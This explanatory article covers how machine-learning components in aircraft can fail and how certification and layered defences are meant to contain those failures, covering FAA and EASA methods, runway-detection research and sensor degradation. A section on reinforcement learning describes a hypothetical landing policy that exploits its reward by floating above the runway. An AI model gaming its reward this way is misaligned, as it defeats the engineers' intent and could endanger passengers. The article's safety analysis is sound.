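# How AI systems in aircraft and airline operations can fail, and how layered safety defences are meant to contain the failures

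## How aviation judges safety, and where machine learning is used

Machine learning is a way of building software by training it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. In aviation, developers are applying it to recognising runways in camera images, advising pilots, predicting when parts will need replacement and planning airline operations. A part of a system built this way, called a learned component, can fail like any other part of an aircraft, but it can also fail in ways that are new to an industry that built its safety methods around machinery and hand-written code.

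Regulators intend to fit components built with machine learning into their existing methods for judging safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Both begin by asking what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board if a function failed. The answer determines how rare the failure must be and how much work the developer must do to prevent it.

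### Failure conditions and how rare they must be

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system safety for large transport aeroplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. This includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so an instrument that shows the wrong altitude has failed, as has one that goes blank. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants, graded from minor to catastrophic. Failures with no effect on safety rank below minor.

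| Failure condition | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on people | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries to passengers | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
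| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aeroplane | Two or more deaths | About 10⁻⁹ |

The severity grade of a failure depends on the phase of flight, the weather and whether anything reveals the fault. For example, a camera system might recognise the runway and pass the runway's position to the autopilot. On a clear day, with both pilots looking at the runway, loss of the output may give the crew a little extra work, which would make the failure condition minor. In fog and close to the ground, a position that is wrong by 30 metres but looks valid could put the aircraft off the paved surface, so engineers would have to consider a hazardous or catastrophic grade. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, observes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than plain loss of function.

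Grading a component's failures in this way does not require understanding how the component works inside. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can make an aircraft lose lift. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. This part of the method therefore applies to learned components with little change.

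The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, comes from the British aviation authority's work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Analysing every hazard jointly proved impractical, so it assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby also reports a justification based on fleet size. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions apiece, a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition means that none should occur in the life of the fleet.

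Modern fleets are much larger than that. Three thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulate 270 million hours. In that time, one failure condition exactly at the ceiling would have about a one-in-four chance of occurring, and a hundred of them would be expected to produce about 27 occurrences in total. The FAA still keeps the figure because it considers the safety achieved in service with it acceptable. It also treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

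### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Engineers must assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however unlikely, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome should require a combination of failures, and the probability of that combination must not exceed the 10⁻⁹ ceiling.

The FAA illustrates the arithmetic with a latent failure, meaning one that nobody detects when it happens. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance at any moment that a backup has silently failed. If the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the aircraft loses both at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though neither system is exceptionally reliable by itself.

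Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the probability of both only if the failures are independent. For that reason, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the developer can show that they are independent. For example, if two computers ran the same runway detector on the same camera image and glare on the lens caused errors in both, this would count as one failure, even though a diagram would show two channels.

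### Assurance levels and traceable software

Engineers can estimate from maintenance records how often hydraulic pumps wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not wear, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. Testing every possible state would expose these failures, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex or highly integrated systems.

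Regulators therefore ask for evidence about how the developer worked. The assurance level specifies how rigorous development and checking must be, and it depends on the worst failure condition to which the component could contribute. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from level A for catastrophic failure conditions to level E for those with no effect on safety (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, 2017). In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. For some objectives, people outside the development team must do the checking.

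Much of this work consists of tracing. Suppose a requirement states that an alert must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers link that sentence to the lines of code that carry it out, and they write tests from the sentence, without looking at the code. Then they measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the gear alert:

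- Below 500 feet with the gear up, the alert sounds.
- Below 500 feet with the gear down, it stays silent.
- Above 500 feet with the gear up, it stays silent.

If the tests never run a line of code, either no requirement calls for it or the engineers left a requirement out. Rushby stresses that this procedure forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes leftover code that might run in circumstances nobody foresaw.

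The limits on failure conditions are rates, but the software objectives concern correctness, and higher software levels add more of these objectives. Rushby asks why more checking of correctness should make software fit for a function that may fail only once in a billion hours. His answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that each additional check raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. On this view, level A software is more likely to be perfect than level B software, though any particular program may still be imperfect.

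Perfection in this sense is stricter than correctness, because the software must meet the requirements that should have been written, not just those that were. Rushby finds that most errors in aircraft software come from faulty requirements, so a program can pass every test traced to its requirements and still do the wrong thing. An assurance level such as A therefore expresses confidence in a process, and engineers cannot derive a failure rate from it.

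### Layered defence

Aircraft designers plan for component failures as well as trying to prevent them. The FAA lists eleven techniques of fail-safe design, including backup systems, physical separation, failure warnings, crew procedures and generous safety margins, and says that one technique alone is seldom adequate. Combining them creates a layered defence, in which several different barriers must all fail before an error causes harm.

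The British psychologist James Reason created the best-known illustration of this idea. He assumed that people make mistakes even in the best organisations, so safety has to come from the conditions under which they work. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes his model as a series of barriers, each with unintended weaknesses, like slices of cheese with holes. The holes open and close over time, and a hazard reaches its victim only when holes in every slice line up by chance.

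In the runway example, the first barrier might compare the position calculated from the camera image with satellite navigation. It would reject a large error but could miss a small one. The pilots might then notice that the runway is not where the display shows it, unless cloud hides it. The third barrier would be a procedure requiring them to abandon the approach if they cannot see the runway at a set height. If each of these three barriers missed one error in a hundred, and the misses were independent, one error in a million would get past all three.

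Such numbers are only illustrative for the human barriers, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. This part of an aircraft's safety case therefore depends on judgement about people. The FAA allows designers to count on a correct response from the crew when the pilots can recognise the failure and the required actions do not overload them.

### Training, model and inference

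A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the function many times on examples with known answers, each time measuring the error and changing the weights slightly to reduce it. For a runway detector, the examples might be photographs on which people have marked the runway's edges. Inference means running the trained model on a new input, such as a camera frame captured during an approach.

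The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed once it enters service, from "learning" AI, whose weights keep changing in operation. Developers can examine a learned model as a finished product and repeat the examination for each new version, but a learning model has no finished version to examine. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations.

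Even when a model is frozen, engineers cannot trace each requirement to the part of the software that meets it. For the gear alert, they can point to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500 feet. For the runway detector, the requirement might be to locate the runway to within a few metres, but no weight or group of weights corresponds to that requirement. Engineers can still use conventional methods to check that the computer performs the model's arithmetic correctly, but not to check that the arithmetic finds runways. The FAA adds that the usual analysis of how a part might fail is also difficult, because a learned component may have abnormal behaviours that nobody has identified or can identify. Both regulators are drafting guidance on the evidence needed where these methods fall short.

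### EASA's levels of AI

How much such a gap matters depends partly on what the component is allowed to do. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the human user. It does not assign products to these levels, so the table uses examples chosen to fit EASA's descriptions.

| Level | Relationship between system and person | Example |
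|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded flight data for storage |
| 1 | The system assists a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | A cockpit aid that compares diversion airports while the pilot chooses |
| 2 | The system decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that steers around obstacles while the crew monitors it and can override it |
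| 3 | The system operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | A drone that selects its own emergency landing site |

The second half of the table draws on real proposals. In an article on EASA's earlier guidance, Inside Unmanned Systems describes an obstacle-detection system that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The flight crew monitors the system and can disconnect it at any time, which would fit Level 2 if the system also acts on what it detects. When EASA (2026) released new draft guidance in June, it explained that the responsible person at Level 3 may be working remotely or not present at all.

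The level describes how person and machine divide the work, while the failure condition describes the harm, so a low level does not necessarily mean low danger. A Level 1 adviser that recommends an airport with a closed runway could contribute to a serious failure condition if a busy crew accepts the recommendation unchecked. EASA accounts for this by tying the required effort to the safety risk and to the degree of reliance on the system. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it suggests that checking the output fully and independently may remove the need for formal qualification. A tool whose output people use unchecked in safety-related work should have to qualify.

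### Uses in late 2026

Autopilots have flown airliners for decades, and many airliners can land themselves in fog. Neither ability depends on machine learning. A conventional automatic landing system follows radio signals to the runway using control equations that engineers wrote, each to meet a specific requirement. Accounts of "AI flying the plane" often confuse this kind of automation with machine learning.

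So far, learned components have mostly been used outside the flight controls. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics in July 2026, reports that AI already supports many commercial operations but that its use in safety-critical roles still faces unsolved certification problems. The FAA's roadmap describes AI entering design, production, airline operations and maintenance, though it mixes present uses with possible ones. In its maintenance example, a tool compares a real part with a computer model of it and calls for preventive maintenance when the two diverge. Such a tool need not contain a learned component. Airlines' planning and dispatch software also has a supporting role.

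One possible exception is ACAS X, the newest family of standards for systems that warn pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft. The FAA attributes its risk models to machine learning, but uses the term loosely. Engineers computed the ACAS X advice by optimising over a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters, which is closer to automated design than to training on examples. Whether ACAS X shows that learned components already protect airline passengers therefore depends on how machine learning is defined.

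Other systems have reached trials and demonstrations. AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a showcase of AI systems in Cologne. One finalist, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what remains uncertain. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decision, which would put the system at Level 1. Another finalist analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification paperwork. Selection for the showcase is little evidence of reliability in service. The US company Merlin is test-flying automation meant to take over work from pilots.

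EASA says it already applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. The FAA handles avionics projects similarly, with papers tailored to each project. A product in one of these projects has not necessarily been approved.

General rules are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and public comment closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by September, and it plans a second proposal to adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Rules for advanced automation (Level 3) are further off, because the June guidance that covers it is also only a proposal. The FAA wants developers to gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have minor effects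 before they move on to more critical uses.

### The accident record

EASA's September paper discusses the risks of learned components, but neither it nor the July article in Military & Aerospace Electronics cites an accident or serious incident attributed to one. Neither is a search of accident databases, so such cases may have occurred.

Even an accident-free record would prove little yet about the safety of learned components. The uses with the most hours are support tools, where a person or another system usually checks the output before it can affect the aircraft. Few learned components have been used where their own error could cause a crash. If such components had flown one million hours without an accident, the true accident rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as three per million hours, which is 3,000 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition.

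Most of the well-documented failures of aircraft automation involved conventional software, whose errors engineers could trace afterwards to a requirement, a line of code or an assumption about the crew. These failures are good evidence about the sensors, warnings, backups and pilots that a machine-learning component also depends on, but weaker evidence about how the component itself will err.

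## How a learned component can be wrong when nothing is broken

A runway detector can give the wrong position for the runway while its camera, computer and code all work as designed. The error comes from the weights set during training, which produce wrong answers for some images. A mechanic would find nothing to repair, and the same image would produce the same wrong answer again.

### Faults and insufficient performance

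A fault is a departure from the design, such as a broken wire, a memory error that changes a stored weight, or a line of code that compares the altitude with 50 feet when the design specifies 500. Engineers can find a fault by comparing the part with its design. Insufficient performance means that a learned component does what training made it do and the result is still wrong. Comparing the component with its design does not reveal this problem, because the weights are exactly those that training produced.

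Conventional software can have a similar problem, since Rushby found that most errors in aircraft software come from faulty requirements. If an engineer wrote 50 feet into the requirement for the landing-gear alert, code that met the requirement would sound the alert too late. Engineers could then correct one sentence and the few lines of code traced to it. A runway detector may make errors even though the requirement to locate the runway is correct. To fix them, the developer has to change the training data or the training method and retrain the model. Retraining alters weights throughout the model, so it can introduce errors on images that the old version handled correctly.

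Insufficient performance fits the FAA's definition of a failure poorly, because the detector never worked on the image in question, so there was no moment when it stopped working as intended. The effect on the aircraft can be just as bad, so engineers can still grade the failure condition. Its rate depends on how often flights produce images that the detector gets wrong.

EASA's *Concept Paper*, its 2024 guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 applications, lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning. Terms vary between authors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of machine-learning failures into interaction, development and physical faults. That scheme would count a gap in the training data as a development fault, but under the narrower definition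 used here, such a gap leads to insufficient performance.

### A runway detector on final approach

A camera-based landing system would give an aircraft a position that does not depend on radio transmitters at the airport. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, describe a design with three stages:

1. A learned component, the detector, draws a box around the runway in the camera image.
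2. Another learned component finds the runway's corners inside the box.
3. A program calculates the aircraft's position from the corners' places in the image and their known coordinates on the ground.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Airbus research that then combines the calculated position with readings from other navigation sensors.

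Suppose the detector has the ODD that Bougacha and colleagues set for their images. It covers daytime approaches in clear weather to runways with painted threshold markings. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway, within 3 degrees of the centreline, and descending at an angle between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees.

Small errors in the image can become large errors in position. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a runway 45 metres wide takes up about 13 pixels at a distance of 3 kilometres. If the program judged distance by that width alone, a one-pixel error would change the calculated distance by more than 200 metres. Shifting the whole runway sideways by one pixel would change the lateral position by only about 3 metres. A real system uses all four corners of the runway, but it has the same weakness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability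 for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn that corner errors of more than two pixels may shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path.

Suppose the detector processes 10 frames a second for the last 60 seconds of the approach, and one frame in 10,000 is wrong by more than the system can tolerate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 600 frames are right is 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent, so about 6 per cent of approaches contain at least one wrong frame. A simple filter could remove almost all of these errors by ignoring any change in position that lasts fewer than three frames. Three wrong frames in a row would occur in fewer than one approach in a billion.

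The result is very different if errors come in runs of 60 frames. At the same average of one wrong frame in 10,000, a run starts only once in 600,000 frames, so runs affect about 0.1 per cent of approaches. But each run lasts six seconds, during which an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers 420 metres. The filter accepts the wrong position after the third frame, because the error by then looks like a steady reading.

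It is more realistic to assume that errors come in runs, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and fixed weights tend to give similar answers for similar images. Errors may also cluster at particular places. If the detector fails on every approach to one airport, and that airport receives a thousandth of the fleet's approaches, the fleet-wide error rate is still 0.1 per cent.

### Ordinary errors inside the ODD

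A detector can be wrong about an image that meets every condition of its ODD and closely resembles its training images. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) show an example of what they describe as a common kind of failure. Their model found the near end of a runway but placed the far end 184 metres too close. Dario and colleagues note that it is rarely possible to explain such errors.

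Researchers usually score a detector by how well its box overlaps the correct one. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match. If a box 100 pixels wide is 10 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is about 0.82, and at 20 pixels it falls to 0.67. They count a box as correct if its overlap is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Average precision combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of runways found, across all confidence levels. It runs from 0 to 100 here, but a score of 90 does not mean that 90 per cent of the frames are right.

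Most of the recent experiments used synthetic images, made with flight simulators or satellite imagery. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, with tests on photographs taken from a real aircraft. The table gives results for daylight images without added corruption.

| Experiment | Test images | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bougacha and colleagues | Synthetic, from airports absent from training | Average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and of 0.75 | 96.7 and 81.2 |
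| Dario and colleagues | 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training | Images with a missed runway or a wrong box, at an overlap of 0.7 | About 20 per cent |
| Chigot and colleagues, trained on real photographs only | 200 real photographs from 8 airports absent from training | Average precision over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95 | 58.6 |
| Valentin and colleagues, 2025 | 1,261 images from the first LARD dataset, split from the training images at random | Average corner error | 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the model |
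| Valentin and colleagues, 2026 | LARD 2.0 test images from four sources | Corner error | Median 1.9 pixels, mean 4.4 pixels |

Bougacha and colleagues' detector found nearly all the runways when a rough box counted as a detection, but its score fell by more than 15 points when the box had to fit more closely. A landing system needs the tighter box, or at least a later stage that can correct a loose one.

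The lowest corner errors come from the easiest test, the 2025 experiment by Valentin and colleagues. It divided images at random, so photographs of one runway could appear in both the training and the validation set. Dario and colleagues avoided this by dividing their images by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar for an independent test. LARD 2.0 is stricter and puts each airport entirely in either the training or the test set. The 2026 experiment used that dataset, and its mean error was 1.6 pixels on training images but 4.4 on test images. The two experiments also used different models and images, so the way the images were divided cannot account for the whole gap between their errors. The mean in 2026 was more than twice the median because a few difficult images, such as those with a partly hidden runway, had very large errors, and those images matter more for safety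 than the median does.

Images outside the ODD seem to explain little of the high error rate that Dario and colleagues found. About a fifth of the images they tested were outside the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. The detector was wrong on 22 per cent of those, compared with just under 20 per cent of the images within the limits. Keeping the aircraft inside its approach limits would therefore have removed few of the errors.

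These percentages are not failure rates for a landing system. Dario and colleagues used a deliberately small network, a strict threshold and single images, without the other sensors or earlier frames a real system would have. Still, assuming one wrong frame in 10,000 is optimistic compared with published results. Scoring images one at a time also does not show how long an error would last on a real approach.

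### Inputs unlike the training data

Training changes a model's weights only to reduce errors on the training examples. If an input is very different from all of them, the model may still give the right answer, but training did not ensure that it would.

Chigot and colleagues measured this by training a runway detector on 1,000 real daytime photographs from 19 airports, then testing it on day and night images from eight other airports. Its average precision was 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night, and in one night photograph it drew no box. At night the pavement, its texture and its colours largely disappear, and rows of lights mark the runway instead.

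They then trained other detectors with synthetic night images from a flight simulator. These scored between 42.0 and 43.8 on the real night photographs, though none had trained on any. Synthetic data can therefore fill part of a gap that developers know about, but the night scores remained well below the daytime ones. Dario and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they altered their test images to imitate fog, blur, glare and camera noise, the share of images with errors ranged from 24 to 82 per cent.

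An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD, then tested it on 8,178 runways seen from slightly outside the limits. It correctly detected 4,632, or 57 per cent. A detector that had also trained on such views found 95 per cent. The term "out-of-distribution" describes the input, regardless of whether the output is correct.

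### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because some irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, if every training image has the runway in the centre, a model can reduce its error by always putting its bounding box near the centre. It will do well on test images with the same layout and badly in a crosswind, when the aircraft's nose points to one side. Valentin and colleagues reduced this risk in 2026 by cropping their images at random positions instead of centring them on the runway.

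A detector can also learn shortcuts from the source of its images. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector entirely on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It performed well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other sources, and they suspect it relied too heavily on the simulator's runway models and textures. A developer with only X-Plane images would have seen good test results and had little reason to look for a problem.

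In 2026 work, Valentin and colleagues looked for shortcuts inside a model by breaking its internal calculations down into 512 recurring patterns and checking how often each was active in images from four sources. They classed a pattern as content if it was about equally active in all four, such as a response to runway edges, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two, such as a response to a simulator's textures. By their measure, content patterns carried about 82 per cent of the total weight in the model's final calculation and style patterns carried 18 per cent.

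This evidence is useful but would not catch every shortcut. An irrelevant feature could still count as content if all four sources share it. All the images show clear daylight, for instance, so a pattern that works only in clear daylight would look the same across the sources. The split is also relative, because the researchers drew the line at the median and so labelled half of the patterns as content whatever they were. Nor does a high content share guarantee accuracy. In the same experiment, a model trained from scratch relied on content almost as much (80 per cent) but had a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

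### Policies that exploit their reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. A program runs the policy in a simulator, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Reward exploitation happens when the policy earns a high reward in a way the engineers did not want.

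Suppose engineers train a policy to land an airliner and, to encourage gentle landings, give it a larger reward for a lower rate of descent at touchdown. The policy could earn the larger reward by holding the aircraft just above the runway until it settles softly. At 65 metres per second, five extra seconds in the air use up 325 metres of runway. The policy isn't penalised for this if the simulator has only long, dry runways, but on a short, wet runway the aircraft could run off the end.

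The landing example is hypothetical, but it shows how this problem differs from a shortcut. A model with a shortcut was trained on the right answers but reproduces them by a poor method, so more varied examples can expose the mistake. In the landing example, the reward itself is wrong, so more training would only make the policy better at floating, and a test that used the same reward would show an improvement. Engineers would have to include the remaining runway length in the reward, and they might still leave out something else that matters.

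The runway detector learns from marked images, not from a reward for its actions, so it cannot fail in quite this way. But the risk extends beyond reinforcement learning. Engineers used optimisation to compute the advice of collision-avoidance systems like ACAS X, which could have the same weakness if the engineers scored the wrong things.

### A runway type missing from the training data

Suppose the ODD allows any paved runway with threshold markings, but every runway in the training data is dark asphalt. On a clear day, the aircraft approaches a pale concrete runway, and the detector draws its box around a dark taxiway beside the runway.

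The component has no fault, because it is working as trained, and the crew has not misused the system, because the operational design domain (ODD) allows this concrete runway. The best classification is an out-of-distribution input inside the ODD, which led to insufficient performance. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution threat" for this combination and give incomplete training data as a possible cause. The developer promised that the system would work on concrete runways but did not train it on enough examples, so the developer has to either add such runways to the data or remove them from the ODD. If the ODD had excluded concrete runways, the same flight would have been outside the system's limits, and the question would be why the crew or the system allowed its use there.

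If the detector had depended on dark pavement instead of the runway's outline and markings, the error would also come from a shortcut. Both descriptions can apply because one concerns the input and the other concerns how the model reaches its answer. If the training data had contained concrete runways with their edges labelled in the wrong places, the labelling would be a fault in the development process, even though the finished component reproduced it faithfully. Such labelling errors can occur in practice. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real photographs automatically from GPS positions and acknowledge that poor calibration or cloud could make some labels wrong.

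The hardest case to classify is an error on a concrete runway when the training set had five concrete runways among 500. There is no agreed number of examples that makes a runway type familiar, so engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the error was ordinary or caused by an unfamiliar input. They would still agree that it happened inside the ODD, which determines who has to fix it.

### Why confidence can be high on a wrong output

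Many learned components give a confidence score with each answer. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given 90 per cent confidence are correct. A miscalibrated component may be right only 60 times out of 100 at the same score.

The model's confidence score comes from the same weights as its answer. In a simple detector, the model adds up the evidence for a runway into one number, and a formula turns that number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. With the commonly used logistic formula, a total of 2.5 gives 92 per cent and a total of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. If a taxiway has unusually bright stripes and the model treats bright stripes as evidence of a runway, both the total and the score rise. The calculation doesn't check whether the model has trained on anything similar.

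Some models also produce an answer whether or not a good one exists. The 2026 model by Valentin and colleagues finds each runway corner by dividing the image into 256 patches and giving every patch a weight. The weights must add up to one, and the corner's position is the weighted average of the patches' positions. The model therefore produces a position for each corner even when the image contains no runway.

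Developers can improve calibration by adjusting the confidence scores to match known error rates, but the improvement holds only for images like those used to make the adjustment. Suppose a detector gives 99 per cent confidence on each of 10,000 clear images and is wrong on 100 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated for clear images. It then gives 99 per cent confidence on each of 100 images taken in fog and is wrong on 60. It is right on 98.4 per cent of all the images, so its average still looks good even though most of its answers in fog are wrong.

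Klushyn and colleagues found this problem in a model designed to report its uncertainty. For each runway corner, the model gives a position and an ellipse that should contain the true corner 95 per cent of the time. On familiar landing images, the stated uncertainty closely matched the actual errors, and removing the most uncertain corners improved the match further. On an approach to Charlotte in fog, which its training data did not represent, the model failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently reflect these failures. The researchers explain that the model had learned how large its errors usually were on its training images, but not how to recognise an unfamiliar image, which requires a separate method.

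Overconfidence is most harmful when another part of the aircraft relies on the stated uncertainty. A navigation filter typically gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller stated error. Suppose the camera's position is off by 30 metres but has a stated error of 1 metre, and satellite navigation is correct with a stated error of 5 metres. In the simplest case, the filter weights each position by the inverse square of its stated error. The combined position is then off by almost 29 metres, because the correct satellite position gets very little weight. If the camera's stated error had been 30 metres, the combined position would be off by less than 1 metre.

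## Degraded, missing and falsified sensor data

A runway detector that is accurate on good images can still misguide an aircraft if the camera supplies bad ones. Bad sensor data takes three forms:

- **Degraded data** still carries part of the true signal. Fog, rain, glare and a dirty lens all degrade a camera image.
- **Missing data** means that no usable signal arrives, because the sensor has died or a transmitter is drowning out the signal.
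- **Plausible but false data** looks like a good reading but is wrong. Examples are a counterfeit satellite signal, a probe stuck at an ordinary value, and a pattern that someone has painted or projected to mislead a camera.

Degraded, missing and false sensor data need different defences. A system can give degraded data less weight if it recognises the loss of quality, and it can replace missing data with data from another source. False data may contain no sign of the error, so the system has to compare it with an independent source. Frozen sensors contributed to the loss of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008, and each of the two 737 MAX crashes began with false readings from a single sensor. Those aircraft ran conventional software, but a machine-learning component would receive the same false readings.

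### From the sensor to the flight path

Bad sensor data can pass from one stage of a control system to the next. One example is the simulated Cessna in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), which taxis at 5 metres per second while a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. Preprocessing shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 pixels and sets its average brightness to 0.5 to reduce the effect of different lighting. A neural network then estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple control law turns these estimates into a rudder command.

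Suppose rain blurs the picture until the centreline merges with the pavement. The network still produces a distance. If it puts the aircraft one metre left of the line when the aircraft is on it, the controller steers right. The next picture is just as blurred, so the error is likely to persist.

A dead camera might send a completely black picture. If preprocessing corrects brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel, the black picture becomes plain grey with an average of 0.5, the same average as a good picture. The network then converts the 128 identical pixel values into a rudder command. A check on average brightness would catch the failure before preprocessing but not after it.

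Suppose someone has painted a bright stripe two metres to the right of the centreline. The camera works and the picture is sharp, but if the network follows the stripe, the controller steadily steers the aircraft two metres off course.

The landing system described earlier has more stages but the same weakness. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the last stage calculates the aircraft's position from the runway points that the detector supplies. If those points are wrong, this stage can calculate a wrong position even when its geometry is correct, and pass it to the guidance system.

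### What range and rate checks miss

Conventional avionics often test sensor readings in two ways. A range check rejects impossible values, such as an altitude of minus 5,000 metres. A rate check rejects impossible changes, such as a climb of 300 metres in a tenth of a second. Dead sensors tend to produce zeros, maximum values or nothing, so these checks catch most of them. A probe stuck at a normal value passes both checks because its reading is possible and doesn't change. Engineers can add a test for readings that never change, but it could also reject true readings that hardly change in steady flight.

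Blur passes for a different reason. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which always lies between their lowest and highest values, so every pixel stays within range and the overall brightness barely changes. But edges become less sharp. If brightness jumps from 60 on the asphalt to 200 on a painted marking, a blur that averages over five pixels turns the jump into a gradual slope, and the model has to place the runway's corner somewhere along it. As the landing example showed, an error of even one or two pixels can matter.

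A gradual shift in position is even harder to detect. EASA looks for spoofing by calculating the speed between successive positions that an aircraft broadcasts and flagging any speed that is physically impossible. This exposes a sudden jump of several kilometres. But if an aircraft is flying at 70 metres per second and a false signal shifts its broadcast position sideways by one metre every second, the calculated speed rises only to 70.007 metres per second. After 23 seconds, the error exceeds half the width of a 45-metre runway.

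### Experiments with degraded images

Properly measuring the effect of weather would require pairs of images that differ only in the weather. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) points out that no aircraft can repeatedly fly through exactly the same position at the same angle and speed in sun, rain and fog. Researchers therefore add the weather to existing images or simulate it.

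Dario and colleagues found error rates of up to 82 per cent in tests that used five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths, to make 15 altered copies of each image. Every copy kept the original's recorded aircraft position and attitude. A check that the aircraft was within its approach limits would therefore have treated a fogged image the same as the clear original.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examined how well an image classifier under development at Airbus withstands corrupted images. The study used formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that no change up to a given size can alter the classifier's answer for an image. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. One likely reason is that noise alters each pixel separately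 and breaks up edges, while a change in brightness leaves their shape intact.

A vision system's accuracy on single images does not show where it will steer the aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) simulated the full loop of camera images, steering and aircraft movement for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that follows a runway centreline using a wing camera. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

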